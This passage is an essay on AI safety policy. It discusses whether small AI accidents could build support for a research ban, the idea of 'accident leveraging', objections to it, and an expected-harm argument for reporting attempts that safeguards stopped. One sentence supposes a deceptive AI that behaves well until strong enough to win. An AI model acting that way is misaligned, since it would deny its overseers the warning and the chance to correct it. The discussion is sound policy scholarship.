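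Safeguards that prevent small accidents may also prevent the warnings those accidents would provide. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne develop this idea in a follow-up paper, *AI Survival Stories*. They describe four ways humanity might survive AI. One is a worldwide ban on dangerous research, and they suggest that accidents could create support for it. They recommend *accident leveraging*, which means using an accident, once one has happened, to push for a ban.

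The most detailed published objections to this follow-up come from Sterri and Skjelbred. They find the basic argument intuitively appealing, but doubt that it is permissible to make serious accidents more likely for the sake of a ban that may never come. They also doubt that accidents would lead to a ban, because companies could describe a small one as a fixable fault and a very large one might come too late. A deceptive AI might also behave well until it was strong enough to win, giving no warning. They would rather use the anger of workers who lose their jobs to automation to build support for a ban, though they admit that this is ethically dubious too.

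In their response to critics (2025), Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne deny that they recommend causing accidents or, in the morally relevant sense, allowing them. They want to put more effort into turning accidents into effective policy. This largely answers the ethical objection, since people can prepare for accidents while still trying to prevent them. Sterri and Skjelbred add a practical reason to do both, which is that campaigners who did nothing to prevent an accident would struggle to make a convincing case from it afterwards.

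A safeguard can prevent an accident and still preserve its value as a warning. Suppose a small accident would do 1 unit of harm and a later catastrophe has an expected harm of 10. If the accident has a 20 per cent chance of prompting reforms that remove the later risk, total expected harm is 1 + 8 = 9 units. A safeguard that blocks the accident and leaves no trace raises the total to 10. A safeguard that blocks it and produces a public report brings the total below 9 if the report has more than a 10 per cent chance of prompting the same reforms, which is half the accident's chance. This is a further reason for reporting rules to cover attempts that a safeguard stopped.
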